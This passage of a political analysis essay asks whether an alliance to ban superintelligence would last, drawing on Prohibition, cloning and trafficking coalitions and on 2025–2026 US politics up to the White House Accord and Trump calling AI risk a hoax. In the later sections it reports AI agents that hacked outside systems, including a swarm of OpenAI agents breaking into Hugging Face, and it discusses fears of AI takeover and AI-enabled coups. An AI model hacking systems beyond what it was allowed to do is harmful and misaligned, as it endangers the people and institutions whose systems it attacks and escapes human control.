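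Many of those who left still held the beliefs that had brought them in. Rockefeller Jr. stopped giving to the League in 1926, after an adviser complained of its "doctored statistics", and called for repeal in a public letter in June 1932. He wrote that he had never drunk alcohol and still wanted others to drink less, but that two or three speakeasies had replaced each saloon, drinking had increased, and people had lost respect for the law. He was probably wrong that drinking had increased, since later research suggests it fell under Prohibition, but an ally can leave just as easily over a mistaken estimate.

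Pauline Sabin, a wealthy New York Republican, changed her mind in a similar way. According to National Geographic (2020), she first supported Prohibition because she thought it would be good for her sons, then saw unregulated speakeasies serving alcohol to the young. In 1929 she founded a women's organisation for repeal, which had well over a million members by 1933. It argued, as the temperance campaigners had, that it was protecting the home. A federal commission reported in 1931 that many workers had a different complaint. They thought the law was meant only for them, since the rich could still buy good liquor.

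García‐Jimeno (2016), in *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*, builds a statistical model around this kind of learning, using records of policing, crime and alcohol laws in American cities. In the model, people hold moral views about drink and beliefs about how much crime a ban will cause. They see how much harm enforcement does, revise those beliefs, and then support stricter or looser enforcement. This can produce a reversal without any great change in moral views.

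Two other accounts give less weight to quarrels within the alliance. *Constitutional Choices* (2018) traces the loss of support in Congress to civil service reform. Politicians had rewarded their followers with jobs as federal prohibition agents, and once the reform ended this practice, they had less reason to defend the ban. Schrad (2007), in *Constitutional Blemishes*, points out that nine other countries in Europe and North America had some form of prohibition when the American ban began, and all nine had repealed it by 1932. Explanations that depend on the Anti-Saloon League or the Rockefellers can't account for those repeals.

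Schrad also describes a compromise that the movement did not adopt. In the 1890s many moderates liked the Gothenburg system, a Swedish arrangement in which a trust of respectable citizens ran the local liquor shops and gave the profits to public causes. But absolutists, who would not bargain with what they considered evil, took control of the movement. In early 1933, months before repeal took effect, Rockefeller Jr. commissioned a study that recommended a similar system, and nearly twenty states later adopted its model law for a state liquor monopoly.

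In 1933, the states ratified the Twenty-First Amendment, which repealed Prohibition, within ten months of Congress proposing it. The lawyer Clarence Darrow had predicted that "hopelessly dry" states would block repeal forever, since thirteen states were enough to stop an amendment.

### Human cloning

The campaign to ban human cloning resembles the one against superintelligence more closely than Prohibition does. It failed even though the technology didn't yet exist, few laboratories could have developed it, and nearly everybody disliked the idea of a cloned person.

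National Journal's *Cloning Begets Diverse Factions* (2002) found three groups of opponents of cloning, who coordinated through email and small meetings. Anti-abortion organisations such as the National Right to Life Committee believed that a human embryo deserved the same protection as any other human. A group led by Bill Kristol, the editor of The Weekly Standard, warned that designer babies would destroy equality. The third group, left-wing supporters of abortion rights, feared that rich parents would buy genetic advantages for their children and that companies would own the means of doing it.

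Jeremy Rifkin, a veteran critic of biotechnology, was the left's most prominent voice. In *Fusion Biopolitics*, published in The Nation, he objected that companies were already patenting human embryos and stem cells, and predicted that social conservatives and left-wing activists would increasingly break with their usual allies on biotechnology. He also admitted to being "very uncomfortable" in this company, according to the Washington Examiner's *Strange Clonefellows*. But he thought both sides believed that human life has value in itself and not only for its usefulness, which would mean they agreed on more than the bill.

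The House passed a ban on all human cloning in 2001 by 265 votes to 162. Both Bernie Sanders, then a congressman, and Tom DeLay, the conservative Republican whip, voted for it. Left-wing lobbyists won over almost twenty Democrats who supported abortion rights, but the ban would have passed 245 to 182 even if twenty had voted against it. The alliance did need the left in the Senate, where the two sides were nearly deadlocked.

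Conservatives adjusted their message accordingly. The National Right to Life Committee played down its own role so that environmentalists could approach liberal senators. When Sam Brownback, the Senate sponsor of the ban, debated it on television, The American Prospect's *Idea Log* observed that he hardly made an anti-abortion case at all, "he was so busy making liberal anti-corporate ones". The magazine opposed the ban and was mocking Brownback, but its observation is a good example of someone borrowing an ally's reasons, and nothing suggests that he had given up his anti-abortion ones.

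The allies disagreed about cloning embryos for research, with no intention of bringing them to birth. Brownback's bill banned this too. *Coalition Urges Ban on All Human Cloning* reported that about a hundred activists and academics on the left signed a letter in 2002 asking for a ban on cloning babies but only a moratorium on cloning for research. Rifkin wanted a permanent ban on both. For an anti-abortion group, a law that allowed research cloning would have been worse than incomplete, because scientists would make embryos and then destroy them.

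A coalition of about seventy companies, universities and patients' associations opposed the ban, arguing that cloned embryos could supply cells to treat Parkinson's disease, diabetes and other illnesses. Nobody had shown that the treatment worked, but the patients, several of them famous, won over some senators whom the ban's supporters might have expected to keep. One was Orrin Hatch of Utah, who had once sponsored a constitutional amendment against abortion. Christian Headlines' *The Battle of the Ban* quotes his explanation that "human life does not begin in the petri dish". Anti-abortion senators turned out to disagree about when life begins, which had hardly mattered when they were debating pregnancy.

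Some signatories whose names had made Rifkin's alliance look broader than it was also left. Quentin Young, a former president of the American Public Health Association, told The American Prospect (*Sins of Petition*) that the statement was "kind of subtle" and that he had "misread it", and he signed a petition defending research cloning. The historian Howard Zinn asked the interviewer to explain the difference between stem cells and cloned embryos, and then regretted signing.

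In June 2002 Richard Hayes, who led one of the left-wing groups, thought no cloning bill was likely to pass. In *Break the Cloning Deadlock* (2002), he urged biomedical scientists and religious conservatives to compromise, but they did not. The House passed the full ban again in 2003, by 241 to 155, and rejected a narrower bill against cloning babies by 231 to 174, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003*. The Senate voted on neither. By June 2004, members of Congress had introduced some 44 cloning bills since 1997, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *In Congress, a cloning stalemate* (2004), but Congress had still not banned the cloning of babies, the one kind of cloning that almost everyone opposed.

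### Human trafficking

Feminists and evangelicals got their law, the Trafficking Victims Protection Act of 2000. It punishes people who force others to work or sell sex, and it helps the victims. The Nation described a woman who came from Africa to look after a child in California, where her employer took her visa and paid her as little as $50 a month. She fled, and later got legal residence under the Act.

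Michael Horowitz of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, helped build the anti-trafficking alliance between feminists and evangelicals. The New Republic's *The Trump Administration Finally Broke the Anti-Trafficking Movement* quotes his boast that it put "soccer moms and Southern Baptists" on the same side. The feminists included Gloria Steinem and Patricia Ireland, then president of the National Organization for Women. They saw trafficking as violence against women, while many evangelicals saw it as slavery and sexual sin.

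The partners were closer than this list of names suggests. Before the law passed, the Clinton administration proposed a definition of prostitution that Steinem, Ireland and other feminist leaders thought would protect traffickers. They wrote to the president to complain and preferred a bill from Chris Smith, an anti-abortion Republican, according to World's *Coming together for all the right reasons*. Carnes (2000) reported that evangelical leaders including Richard Land and Charles Colson signed a letter the same month. These feminists and evangelicals shared a policy as well as a bill, because they agreed that prostitution was itself a form of abuse.

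Opponents of trafficking disagreed about prostitution. In *Rescuing trafficking from ideological capture*, the law professor Janie Chuang contrasts neo-abolitionists, who want to end all prostitution, with non-abolitionists, who distinguish forced prostitution from the kind that adults choose. In 1999, before the law passed, some feminist groups wanted it to legalise prostitution in order to weaken the criminal gangs, according to Christianity Today's *Alliance Targets Sex Trafficking* (1999). Among religious groups, evangelicals insisted on sanctions against countries that tolerated trafficking, and an official of the National Council of Churches blamed the evangelicals for preventing a united religious front.

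The Act passed with these questions partly open, and the allies then fought over how it was administered. Chuang describes how neo-abolitionists gained influence and the government put anti-prostitution conditions on its grants and contracts. Organisations that worked with prostitutes without condemning prostitution now had a reason to oppose their former allies. In 2007 campaigners wanted the federal law to cover all pimping, not only cases of force, fraud or coercion. In Christianity Today's *Group Wants to Add Pimping to Anti-Trafficking Bill* (2007), Ann Jordan of the human rights group Global Rights objected that Congress's power over trafficking came from the constitutional ban on slavery, which could hardly cover every prostitution offence.

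Nobody had changed their mind about slavery. The allies shared a principle but disagreed about which cases it covered, as in Sunstein's example of people who agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion.

The Act needed renewal every few years, and Congress renewed it easily three times. It lapsed in 2011 over a different issue. The Department of Health and Human Services had declined to renew a grant to the Catholic bishops, who ran services for trafficking victims but would not refer them for abortions or contraception. Bewley (2014), in *A New Form of "Ideological Capture"*, describes campaigners' astonishment that a law with almost universal support in Congress expired in a partisan fight. Congress revived it in 2013 as part of the Violence Against Women Act, which had itself divided evangelicals, according to Christianity Today's *Violence Against Women Act (Which Split Evangelicals)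 Headed for Reapproval* (2013).

The New Republic dates the movement's final break to the first Trump administration. The law was then twenty years old.

### Criminal justice

For about four decades, American conservatives competed to be tough on crime. Then Republican-controlled states such as Texas, Georgia and Mississippi began passing laws to send fewer people to prison. Liberals had wanted this for years, mostly because they thought the system was cruel and unfair to Black Americans.

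The political scientists David Dagan and Steven Teles argue in *Prison break* (2016) that conservatives changed their position on prisons for reasons of their own. They reject the usual explanation that prisons had become too expensive. Some conservatives came to see prisons as one more costly government programme that didn't work. Others believed in redemption, including Colson, who had gone to prison after the Watergate scandal and founded a ministry to prisoners. Dagan and Teles write that liberals and foundations could help this process along, but "cannot manufacture it".

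The distinction affects how long the alliance would last, because a governor who cares only about the budget may lose interest when tax receipts recover, whereas someone who thinks the state is abusing its power has a lasting reason to stay. Dagan and Teles rely partly on interviews with leading conservative reformers, who had an obvious reason to present their change of mind as principled. But the reformers were also admitting that their own side had been wrong for decades, which politicians are reluctant to do.

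Reviewers and the authors soon had doubts about how deep the change went. Washington Monthly's *How Do You Get Ideologues to Change Their Minds* (2016) described the book's claim that the old get-tough politics had "all but evaporated" as premature. In *The Precarious New Republican Orthodoxy on Crime* (Frum, July 2016), Teles and Frum discussed how Donald Trump's rise might end conservative reform. On the eve of the election, Teles's *Why Criminal Justice Reform Still Needs the Right* (Cato Unbound, 2016) looked back on the optimism of a year before.

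Trump won, and in December 2018 he signed the First Step Act, the largest federal criminal justice reform in years. The Senate had passed it 87 to 12. The act shortened some mandatory sentences and let many prisoners earn earlier release by taking part in training and treatment. Teles had been right to worry about a law-and-order president, but Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, had taken up the cause, and conservative organisations had spent years making it respectable.

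Liberals and conservatives both accepted less than they wanted. Dagan and Teles had warned in *Unlikely Allies in Prison Reform* that liberals might have to accept electronic monitoring and paternalistic rehabilitation programmes, and conservatives higher spending on parole and services. The First Step Act followed roughly that pattern. It left out many categories of prisoner and did nothing directly for people in state prisons, who are the great majority of prisoners.

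The alliance behind the First Step Act weakened after the law passed. Murders rose sharply in 2020, and Republicans returned to attacking Democrats as soft on crime. Ron DeSantis, who had voted for an early version of the Act as a congressman, called it a "jailbreak bill" as a presidential candidate in 2023 and promised to seek its repeal. He lost the nomination to Donald Trump, who had signed the Act, and it was still in force when Trump returned to office in 2025. Carrying out the law was also slow. The Justice Department took three years to publish its final rule on how prisoners could earn earlier release, in January 2022.

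### Comparing the four

| Alliance | Did the law outlive it? | Did members change their reasons? | Ban or programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | No, repeal came within fourteen years | Many kept their reasons but decided that the ban did harm | A ban that needed constant policing |
| Human cloning | Congress passed no ban | Some left-wing signers withdrew; conservatives borrowed the left's arguments | A ban |
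| Human trafficking | Yes, despite a lapse in 2011 | Mostly no; they disagreed about what the law should cover | A programme that needed renewal |
| Criminal justice | Yes, at least until 2025 | Many conservatives did, before the federal law passed | Changes to sentences, and a programme |

The two programmes lasted and the two bans did not. One explanation is that a programme creates people with a reason to defend it, such as the charities that help trafficking victims, while a ban mostly creates people who want to evade it. Renewal also gives the allies a chance to repair a law, though in 2011 it led to a fight about abortion. But the programmes were also easier to defend because few people speak up for traffickers, whereas millions of Americans wanted to drink. These four cases don't show which explanation is right.

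Depth of conviction was a poor predictor of who would stay. Rockefeller Jr. passed Rawls's test for a lasting agreement, because his family's objection to drink never depended on lacking the power to impose another view. He still left, because Prohibition seemed to be increasing drinking. It would have been more useful to ask what he expected the law to do and what evidence would show that it had failed. Only the prison reformers clearly adopted a new conviction. They did so over years, with help from people their own movement already trusted, and most had adopted it before the largest federal vote.

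In three of the cases, the worst trouble came from defining what the allies had agreed to oppose. Someone had to decide whether intoxicating liquor included beer, whether cloning included research on embryos, and whether trafficking included all prostitution. The Volstead Act settled the question for liquor after the amendment had passed, and supporters felt misled. The opponents of cloning tried to settle theirs beforehand and never got a law. The allies against superintelligence would have to define which systems a ban covers, and doing so looks risky either before or after the ban passes.

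A ban on superintelligence would need policing, as Prohibition did, and the chip tracking and inspections that MIRI favours would have to continue for as long as the ban. But it would bind a few companies with enormous data centres, so the police would not have to search people's homes. Mass disobedience, which turned Rockefeller against Prohibition, is therefore less likely than the kind of opposition that defeated the cloning ban. Patients who believed that the research would cure them persuaded senators who had seemed certain to support that ban to vote against it. A ban on superintelligence could meet similar opposition, because AI companies also promise cures.

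## When AI companies become politically friendly

Besides promising cures, AI companies can try to please their critics politically. Many people on the populist right think that liberals run the AI industry and that chatbots repeat liberal opinions. A company could replace its managers, or change the opinions its chatbot expresses, without slowing its work on superintelligence.

### The argument on LessWrong

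At the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, said that technology founders were as heroic as the Founding Fathers. Geoffrey Miller then told Sankar that the AI industry "shares virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism". The Verge reported the confrontation. After a LessWrong user posted excerpts from the article, readers argued about whether people who fear misalignment should want allies like these.

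Miller thought AI safety advocates should ally with national conservatives. He wrote that people with contempt for AI safety, such as the investor David Sacks, had a big influence on Trump, and that national conservatives were well placed to oppose them. A commenter called dr_s doubted that such allies would stay, because many of their complaints looked like "ideological pet peeves" about chatbots with "woke" values. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok was already an attempt to remove those values, and dr_s expected Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to do the same if it helped the company survive. This "MAGA AI", dr_s thought, would satisfy most of the critics, and the rest would have too little influence to matter.

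Miller asked how many Trump supporters dr_s had talked with about AI safety, and whether dr_s's impressions of them came mostly from the news. dr_s cited the quotations in the article and the movement's behaviour on other issues, which suggested that loyalty to Trump mattered more to its members than any particular belief. An alliance with the movement therefore had "a single point of failure", dr_s argued, because a huge share of the allies would disappear if Trump decided that AI was good. dr_s granted that some individuals were more principled, but thought this was little help to anyone allying with a whole movement.

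dr_s had no objection to religious allies. The Catholic Church would be a good one, because it would be "fairly coherent" on the subject, and so would American Christian groups whose main motive was their faith. Liberals, on the other hand, were as easy to buy off as Trump's supporters, since a company only had to make its chatbot politically correct.

Some readers thought dr_s was asking too much. One compared the situation to America's alliance with the Soviet Union in the Second World War, and another was happy with anybody who wanted to stop the companies "for whatever reason". The wartime alliance worked, but its members needed each other only until they won, and they fell out soon afterwards. A ban on superintelligence has no such end point, so its supporters would have to keep cooperating indefinitely.

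Neither Miller nor dr_s had good evidence about Trump's supporters. dr_s was generalising from quotations that a reporter had chosen. Miller had discussed AI with people throughout the three-day conference, but its roughly 1,200 registered attendees included many administration staff and were not typical voters. Another commenter, ChristianKl, pointed out that Miller already belonged to the AI safety community, so his convictions showed little about what Trump's supporters believed.

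### Which objections depend on the owner

Miller soon posted the text of his conference talk, which allows a more careful check of his objections. If devout national conservatives bought every AI company and kept building superintelligence by the same methods, some of those objections would no longer apply, but most still would.

| Objection in the talk | Would the new owners meet it? |
|---|---|
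| Superintelligence could exterminate humanity | No, because they couldn't control it either |
| Students use AI to avoid learning | No |
| AI tutors would teach children "Bay Area leftist" values | Yes, by training in different values |
| Nobody would ever have a job again | No |
| Artificial partners would replace marriage | Only if they refused to sell them |
| Superintelligence is a false god | No, though its makers would no longer despise religion |
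| The builders are "our political enemies" | Yes |

Miller's objection to AI tutors is the clearest example of one that a company could meet. He conceded that superintelligent systems could make great personal tutors, but asked whether the companies would nudge children towards family values and Christianity or away from them. A company that wanted conservative customers could sell a Christian tutor. Miller also accepts some AI products, and advises Keeper, which uses narrow AI to match people who want marriage and children.

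A company can make political concessions easily. It can change a chatbot's opinions with some retraining, or sometimes just with new instructions, and it can appoint a few well-connected conservatives. But meeting the objection about jobs would mean giving up much of the revenue that investors expect. A company under pressure will therefore offer the political concessions first, and critics who mainly wanted those will have no further reason to fight.

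Neither change affects the misalignment argument, which doesn't depend on the owner's politics or the model's opinions. A system trained to praise the family could be just as dangerous as one trained to praise diversity. An agreeable chatbot may even make matters worse if people take what it says as evidence that the company has it under control.

dr_s probably underestimated how many of the right's objections would survive. Someone else in the discussion listed a dozen complaints from The Verge's article, and only two of them clearly depend on who runs the companies. These were the suppression of conservative ideas and rule by unaccountable elites with no national loyalty. Mass unemployment, addiction and pupils who can no longer think for themselves would be problems under any management. But a list doesn't show how much each complaint matters, and a person with five complaints may care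 mostly about one.

### Public ownership and the left

Critics on the left often object to corporate control, so the equivalent concession to them would be public ownership. This would fully meet some of their objections, such as Joseph Gordon-Levitt's complaint about making money from advertising to children, because a public owner wouldn't need that money. It might also satisfy the AI Populists, whose main concern is who has power, if they trusted the government.

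Nationalising AI companies in 2026 would have put them under Donald Trump, and few left-wing critics would have called that public control. Some of them might accept the same arrangement under a president they liked. Their objection to corporate owners is partly about who holds power, so an election could remove it as easily as a new chief executive could satisfy a conservative.

Workers would have a more lasting complaint, because a publicly owned superintelligence could still take their jobs, although the state could share out the income. In his talk, Miller said that the companies expect to automate all labour and then fund a universal welfare state through taxes, at a cost of perhaps $20 trillion a year. He doubted that they would keep paying for generations. Public ownership would remove that doubt, since the state would no longer depend on the executives' promises. But Miller would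 still be appalled, because he fears a country in which families live on welfare and work has lost its dignity. This settlement would divide the alliance, since a socialist might accept as fair an outcome close to the one Miller was warning against.

### Grok and the order against "woke AI"

Musk wanted a less liberal chatbot but had trouble getting the one he wanted. His company xAI launched Grok in 2023 as an alternative to chatbots he considered too politically correct. In July 2025, days after he announced an improved version, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologised.

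On 23 July 2025, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It told federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and it singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI. The order applied only to government purchases and did not limit how capable a model could be. It was almost exactly the kind of concession dr_s had in mind, because it addressed models' politics but none of the right's other objections to AI.

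The National Conservatism Conference met about six weeks after the order, and nearly all the speakers were still deeply suspicious of the technology industry, according to The Verge. In his closing remarks, Bannon called AI "a bottomless pit" and said he did not want people in Silicon Valley making decisions for Americans. Michael Toscano suggested that conservatives learn from labour unions, which had long experience of confronting new technology. Mike Benz gave a talk on AI censorship, even though the order had addressed a similar subject. Despite Grok's politics, one of the dozen complaints was about its "hentai sex bots", the animated companions that xAI had introduced that summer.

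Religious critics also kept campaigning. Johnnie Moore, Walter Kim and Bannon all signed both joint documents after the order, and Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Neither Moore nor Kim has made a well-known statement about Grok or the order, so their signatures show only that Grok and the order did not stop them from campaigning.

This is weak evidence against dr_s's prediction. Critics whom the order satisfied would have had no reason to sign anything afterwards, so we can't tell from a list of signers how many had dropped out. Bannon is a better test because he was already an outspoken critic before July 2025. But dr_s had allowed for principled individuals, and the prediction was about the movement behind them.

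### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had been arguing for slower development, signed it but called it only "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

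Grok and the 2025 order offered critics a change in what chatbots said, while the accord offered them a safety policy and brought the heads of the companies together with the president. Conservatives who had worried about AI could now reassure themselves that Trump was dealing with it. The conservative site Townhall made that argument in *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (Bolt, 2026).

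Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who had spoken about AI and unemployment at the 2025 conference, was not satisfied, and on the day of the signing he announced a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design. The next day he chaired a hearing on AI agents that had hacked outside systems, and argued that if a product shuts down a bank or a hospital emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) noted that this put him at odds with the White House and much of his party. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that, the day after the hearing, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had a bill that would impose civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents.

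Hawley had once attacked social media companies for allegedly censoring conservatives, which friendlier owners could stop, but liability for a crashed hospital system doesn't depend on the owner's politics. He has also sponsored a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. So he still had reasons to support regulation after the companies made peace with Trump, as Miller would have predicted. But the other Republicans on his subcommittee mostly stayed closer to the president. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, describes a divided party in which Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, preferred a voluntary framework and John Thune, the Senate leader, expected to need at least "light touch" regulation eventually.

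Bannon's reaction would be more informative than Hawley's, because Bannon speaks to Trump's most committed supporters. Two weeks before the accord, he and Bernie Sanders had appeared at the gathering described in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026). But he seems to have made no widely reported statement about the accord in the days after the signing. He may have been avoiding a quarrel with Trump, or he may have commented without being reported, since he broadcasts for hours on most days and reporters don't repeat everything he says. Moore and Kim also seem to have made no widely reported statement. The lack of reported statements is not evidence that the accord won them over.

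James Poulos of Blaze Media, the company that grew out of Beck's website, did respond in something like religious terms. In *It's a big deal that the landmark new AI agreement is shockingly uneventful* (Poulos, 2026), he ranked the White House meeting among the most momentous political occasions in American history, but wrote that neither laws nor algorithms "will save us". He warned that people who suddenly gain great power are tempted "to mistake possession for mastery". This objection would apply to any owner, however friendly. But it doesn't help a campaign for a ban, because someone who expects so little from laws may not work hard to pass one.

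The left attacked the accord at once. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reported criticism of a nonbinding pledge. *Trump Just Pledged to Let AI Companies Do Whatever They Want* (Aronoff, 2026) said Trump and the executives shared a "sense of total impunity". The World Socialist Web Site's *Trump condemns regulation in meeting with technology oligarchs* (2026) comes from a movement that wants major industries under public ownership, but it too complained that Trump had condemned government oversight. If binding rules would satisfy most of these critics, the companies could win them over by conceding much less than nationalisation.

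A company that courts Trump gives the left another reason to oppose it, which may partly protect the alliance. In the earlier example with invented numbers, two blocs of 20 senators each had an 80 percent chance of staying, and another 25 senators always stayed. If whatever drove one bloc away made the other stay, the two would never leave together. The alliance could then always block a hostile bill, compared with 96 percent of the time if the blocs decided independently. Its chance of passing its own bill would fall from 64 to 60 percent, because that requires both blocs.

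On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage and asked Congress to write the new term into law. This could hurt the alliance, because most people had until then used "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability. If the new usage spreads, a call to prohibit superintelligence will sound like a call to prohibit translation software and medical imaging too. Andrew Critch described alliances that grow because a word has several meanings, but an opponent could also shrink this alliance by adding a meaning that few of its members intended. Salon reported in October that technology leaders had embraced the label, while Trump was calling critics of AI "the enemy".

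### Putting one's own people in charge

Politically friendly owners may tempt people to stop supporting checks on AI companies, whether those people fear misuse or dislike the companies' politics. Some safety advocates worry that a small group could use a powerful, obedient AI to seize control of a country. The obvious protection is to spread power and require outside checks, many of which would also help against a disobedient AI. But a politician with this fear might prefer to make sure the group consists of political allies.

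A commenter in an online discussion of such coups wrote that in "a cynical world", leaders would install allies to supervise or run the AI companies and take action against people they disliked. They might even speed up the race with China. The commenter made clear that this was not a recommendation. Another commenter replied that these actions amounted to "doing a coup before someone else does".

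A third participant pointed out that the plan also has a practical flaw. Only one small group can win such a contest, so almost everyone who tries will lose, and the allies they install may not stay loyal. The participant's example was OpenAI and effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI safety. In 2023 OpenAI's board, which included two directors with ties to the movement, dismissed Altman. He returned within days, and those two directors left.

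Each part of the alliance against superintelligence could be won over by its own version of this plan. A populist might accept a company with a trusted nationalist on its board, and a progressive might accept one with union representatives. Safety advocates who put their hopes in Anthropic already favour a particular developer. They have technical reasons for this, but they too would be tolerating superintelligence as long as the right people were building it. Because the factions would want different people, they would end up competing for influence over the companies they had set out to stop.

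### Trump's movement and Silicon Valley

The companies' own alliance with Trump also lacks shared reasons. Technology investors want growth and few rules, while much of Trump's movement distrusts large companies and fears for its jobs. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026), published by Axios, nevertheless called the "marriage of convenience" between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley "remarkably durable". The two sides had grown closer even as Trump lost support elsewhere.

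The alliance had already survived one serious shock. In May 2026, the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough that officials considered a plan to review advanced models for up to 90 days before release. Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was far too long in AI and could let China catch up, and Trump weakened the plan.

In *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*, Basu (2026) suggests that personal ties did much to bring Trump and the AI companies together. Sacks spent a year as Trump's AI adviser and then became co-chair of the president's science council. He also co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast by technology investors. Another of its hosts, David Friedberg, sits on the council with the investor Marc Andreessen and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Money helps too. Sacks has endorsed a midterm election operation of more than $100 million that supports Trump's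 AI agenda and punishes candidates who want stricter rules. By the time of the accord, Basu writes, the two sides' fortunes were so closely linked that neither could disown a failure.

In Rawls's terms this is a truce, since each side keeps to it for what it gets. It has lasted because both sides would lose a lot by leaving. Members of the alliance against superintelligence may have firmer principles than Trump's technology allies, but they have less to lose. They share declarations and conference platforms, and most could leave without losing an office or an investment.

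Yet staying with the companies could also become politically riskier. Basu cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74 percent of Americans did not trust AI executives and only 34 percent expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. Trump's approval had fallen to a record low. Jason Roe, a Republican strategist, told Politico after the accord that politicians who seized on worries about AI would probably reach voters beyond their own party, which gives ambitious Republicans a reason to follow Hawley.

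## When the party leader calls the danger a hoax

On LessWrong, dr_s had predicted that a huge share of right-wing allies would disappear if Trump decided that AI was good. Trump had favoured the industry since returning to office, but in September 2026 he went further and denied that AI was dangerous. After that, a Trump supporter who accepted the misalignment argument had to disagree with him about the danger as well as the policy.

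### The warnings and Trump's reply

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. A senior researcher still at the company put the chance at roughly 10 percent within a decade. On 12 September Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over "the entire internet", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Elon Musk and Sam Altman quickly agreed with him, though Altman later said that slowing down did not mean stopping.

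Trump answered the next day, on a visit to Ireland, by calling people who wanted to slow AI a negative force. On Monday 14 September he posted about it repeatedly on Truth Social, his social media site. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that he called fears of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax and compared them to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

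Trump was less dismissive in other posts that day. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. These posts contradict his claim that the danger is a hoax, because they imply that there is something to guard against. But a supporter who worried about AI could stay worried and still be loyal to Trump, by believing that he was dealing with the problem.

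David Sacks supported Trump with a more careful argument. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes posts in which he told Amodei and Altman that they were free to slow down and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". If they carried on at the same speed, he wrote, people would know that the warnings were a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop". He also suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Vice President JD Vance said that a company building Frankenstein should stop rather than ask the government for regulation.

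Sacks and Trump appealed to the distrust of big companies that had brought many populists into the alliance. Someone who thinks AI executives are liars can conclude that the government must restrain them, or that their warnings are lies too. This distrust helped the alliance while the companies were promising abundance, but it gave people a reason to ignore the companies once they began to warn of disaster. Safety advocates had worried mostly that companies would win the populists over by becoming friendlier, and less that a company might discredit the misalignment argument by agreeing with it.

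On 19 September Trump called the campaign against AI a hoax of the "Radical Left" and promised an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force. On 21 September he said that robots would not be attacking people any time soon (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*, 2026). On 29 September he signed the White House Accord. On 4 October he put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new body that also included Vance and the Treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). So within three weeks his supporters had heard that the danger was a hoax, that he would protect them from it, and that he had made a deal with the companies about safety.

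### An experiment on party cues

A party cue is a signal from a party or its leader that prompts supporters to adopt a position. Cues are hard to study because leaders usually say what their supporters already think. If a Republican president and Republican voters both want lower taxes, either could have persuaded the other.

The political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope found a way around this in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). They collected ten policies, including the minimum wage, on which Trump had taken both a liberal and a conservative position at different times, so they could attribute either one to him without making anything up. In a survey in early 2017, they randomly assigned people to hear that Trump held the liberal position, that he held the conservative one, or nothing about him. Everyone then gave an opinion on the policy. Because of the random assignment,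 any difference between the groups' answers came from what people had been told about Trump.

Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told Trump had taken. The cue worked best on people who knew little about politics, strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, and self-described conservatives. Its effect on conservatives is surprising, because a conservative with firm principles should have resisted a liberal cue. Barber and Pope concluded that many Republicans were more loyal to a group than to a set of ideas, which is close to what dr_s believed about Trump's movement.

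If AI is like those ten policies, Trump's posts should have moved ordinary Republican voters most and well-informed activists like Steve Bannon least. The effect on Republican lawmakers is harder to predict because they know a lot about politics, but those who contradict Trump may face a challenger he supports in the next primary.

The experiment is an imperfect guide to September 2026. Participants heard one cue and answered at once, whereas people following the news that month also heard Amodei, Altman, Musk and several Republican senators contradict Trump. The survey could not show whether participants had changed their minds or were just showing support for a new president, or how long the effect lasted. The cue also concerned policies, while Trump was now making a factual claim. People might defer to him on the right minimum wage and still believe that an AI system had broken into another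 company. A cue can also shift the average without changing most people's opinions, which matters for an alliance that needs only some Republicans.

### Bannon sides with Sanders

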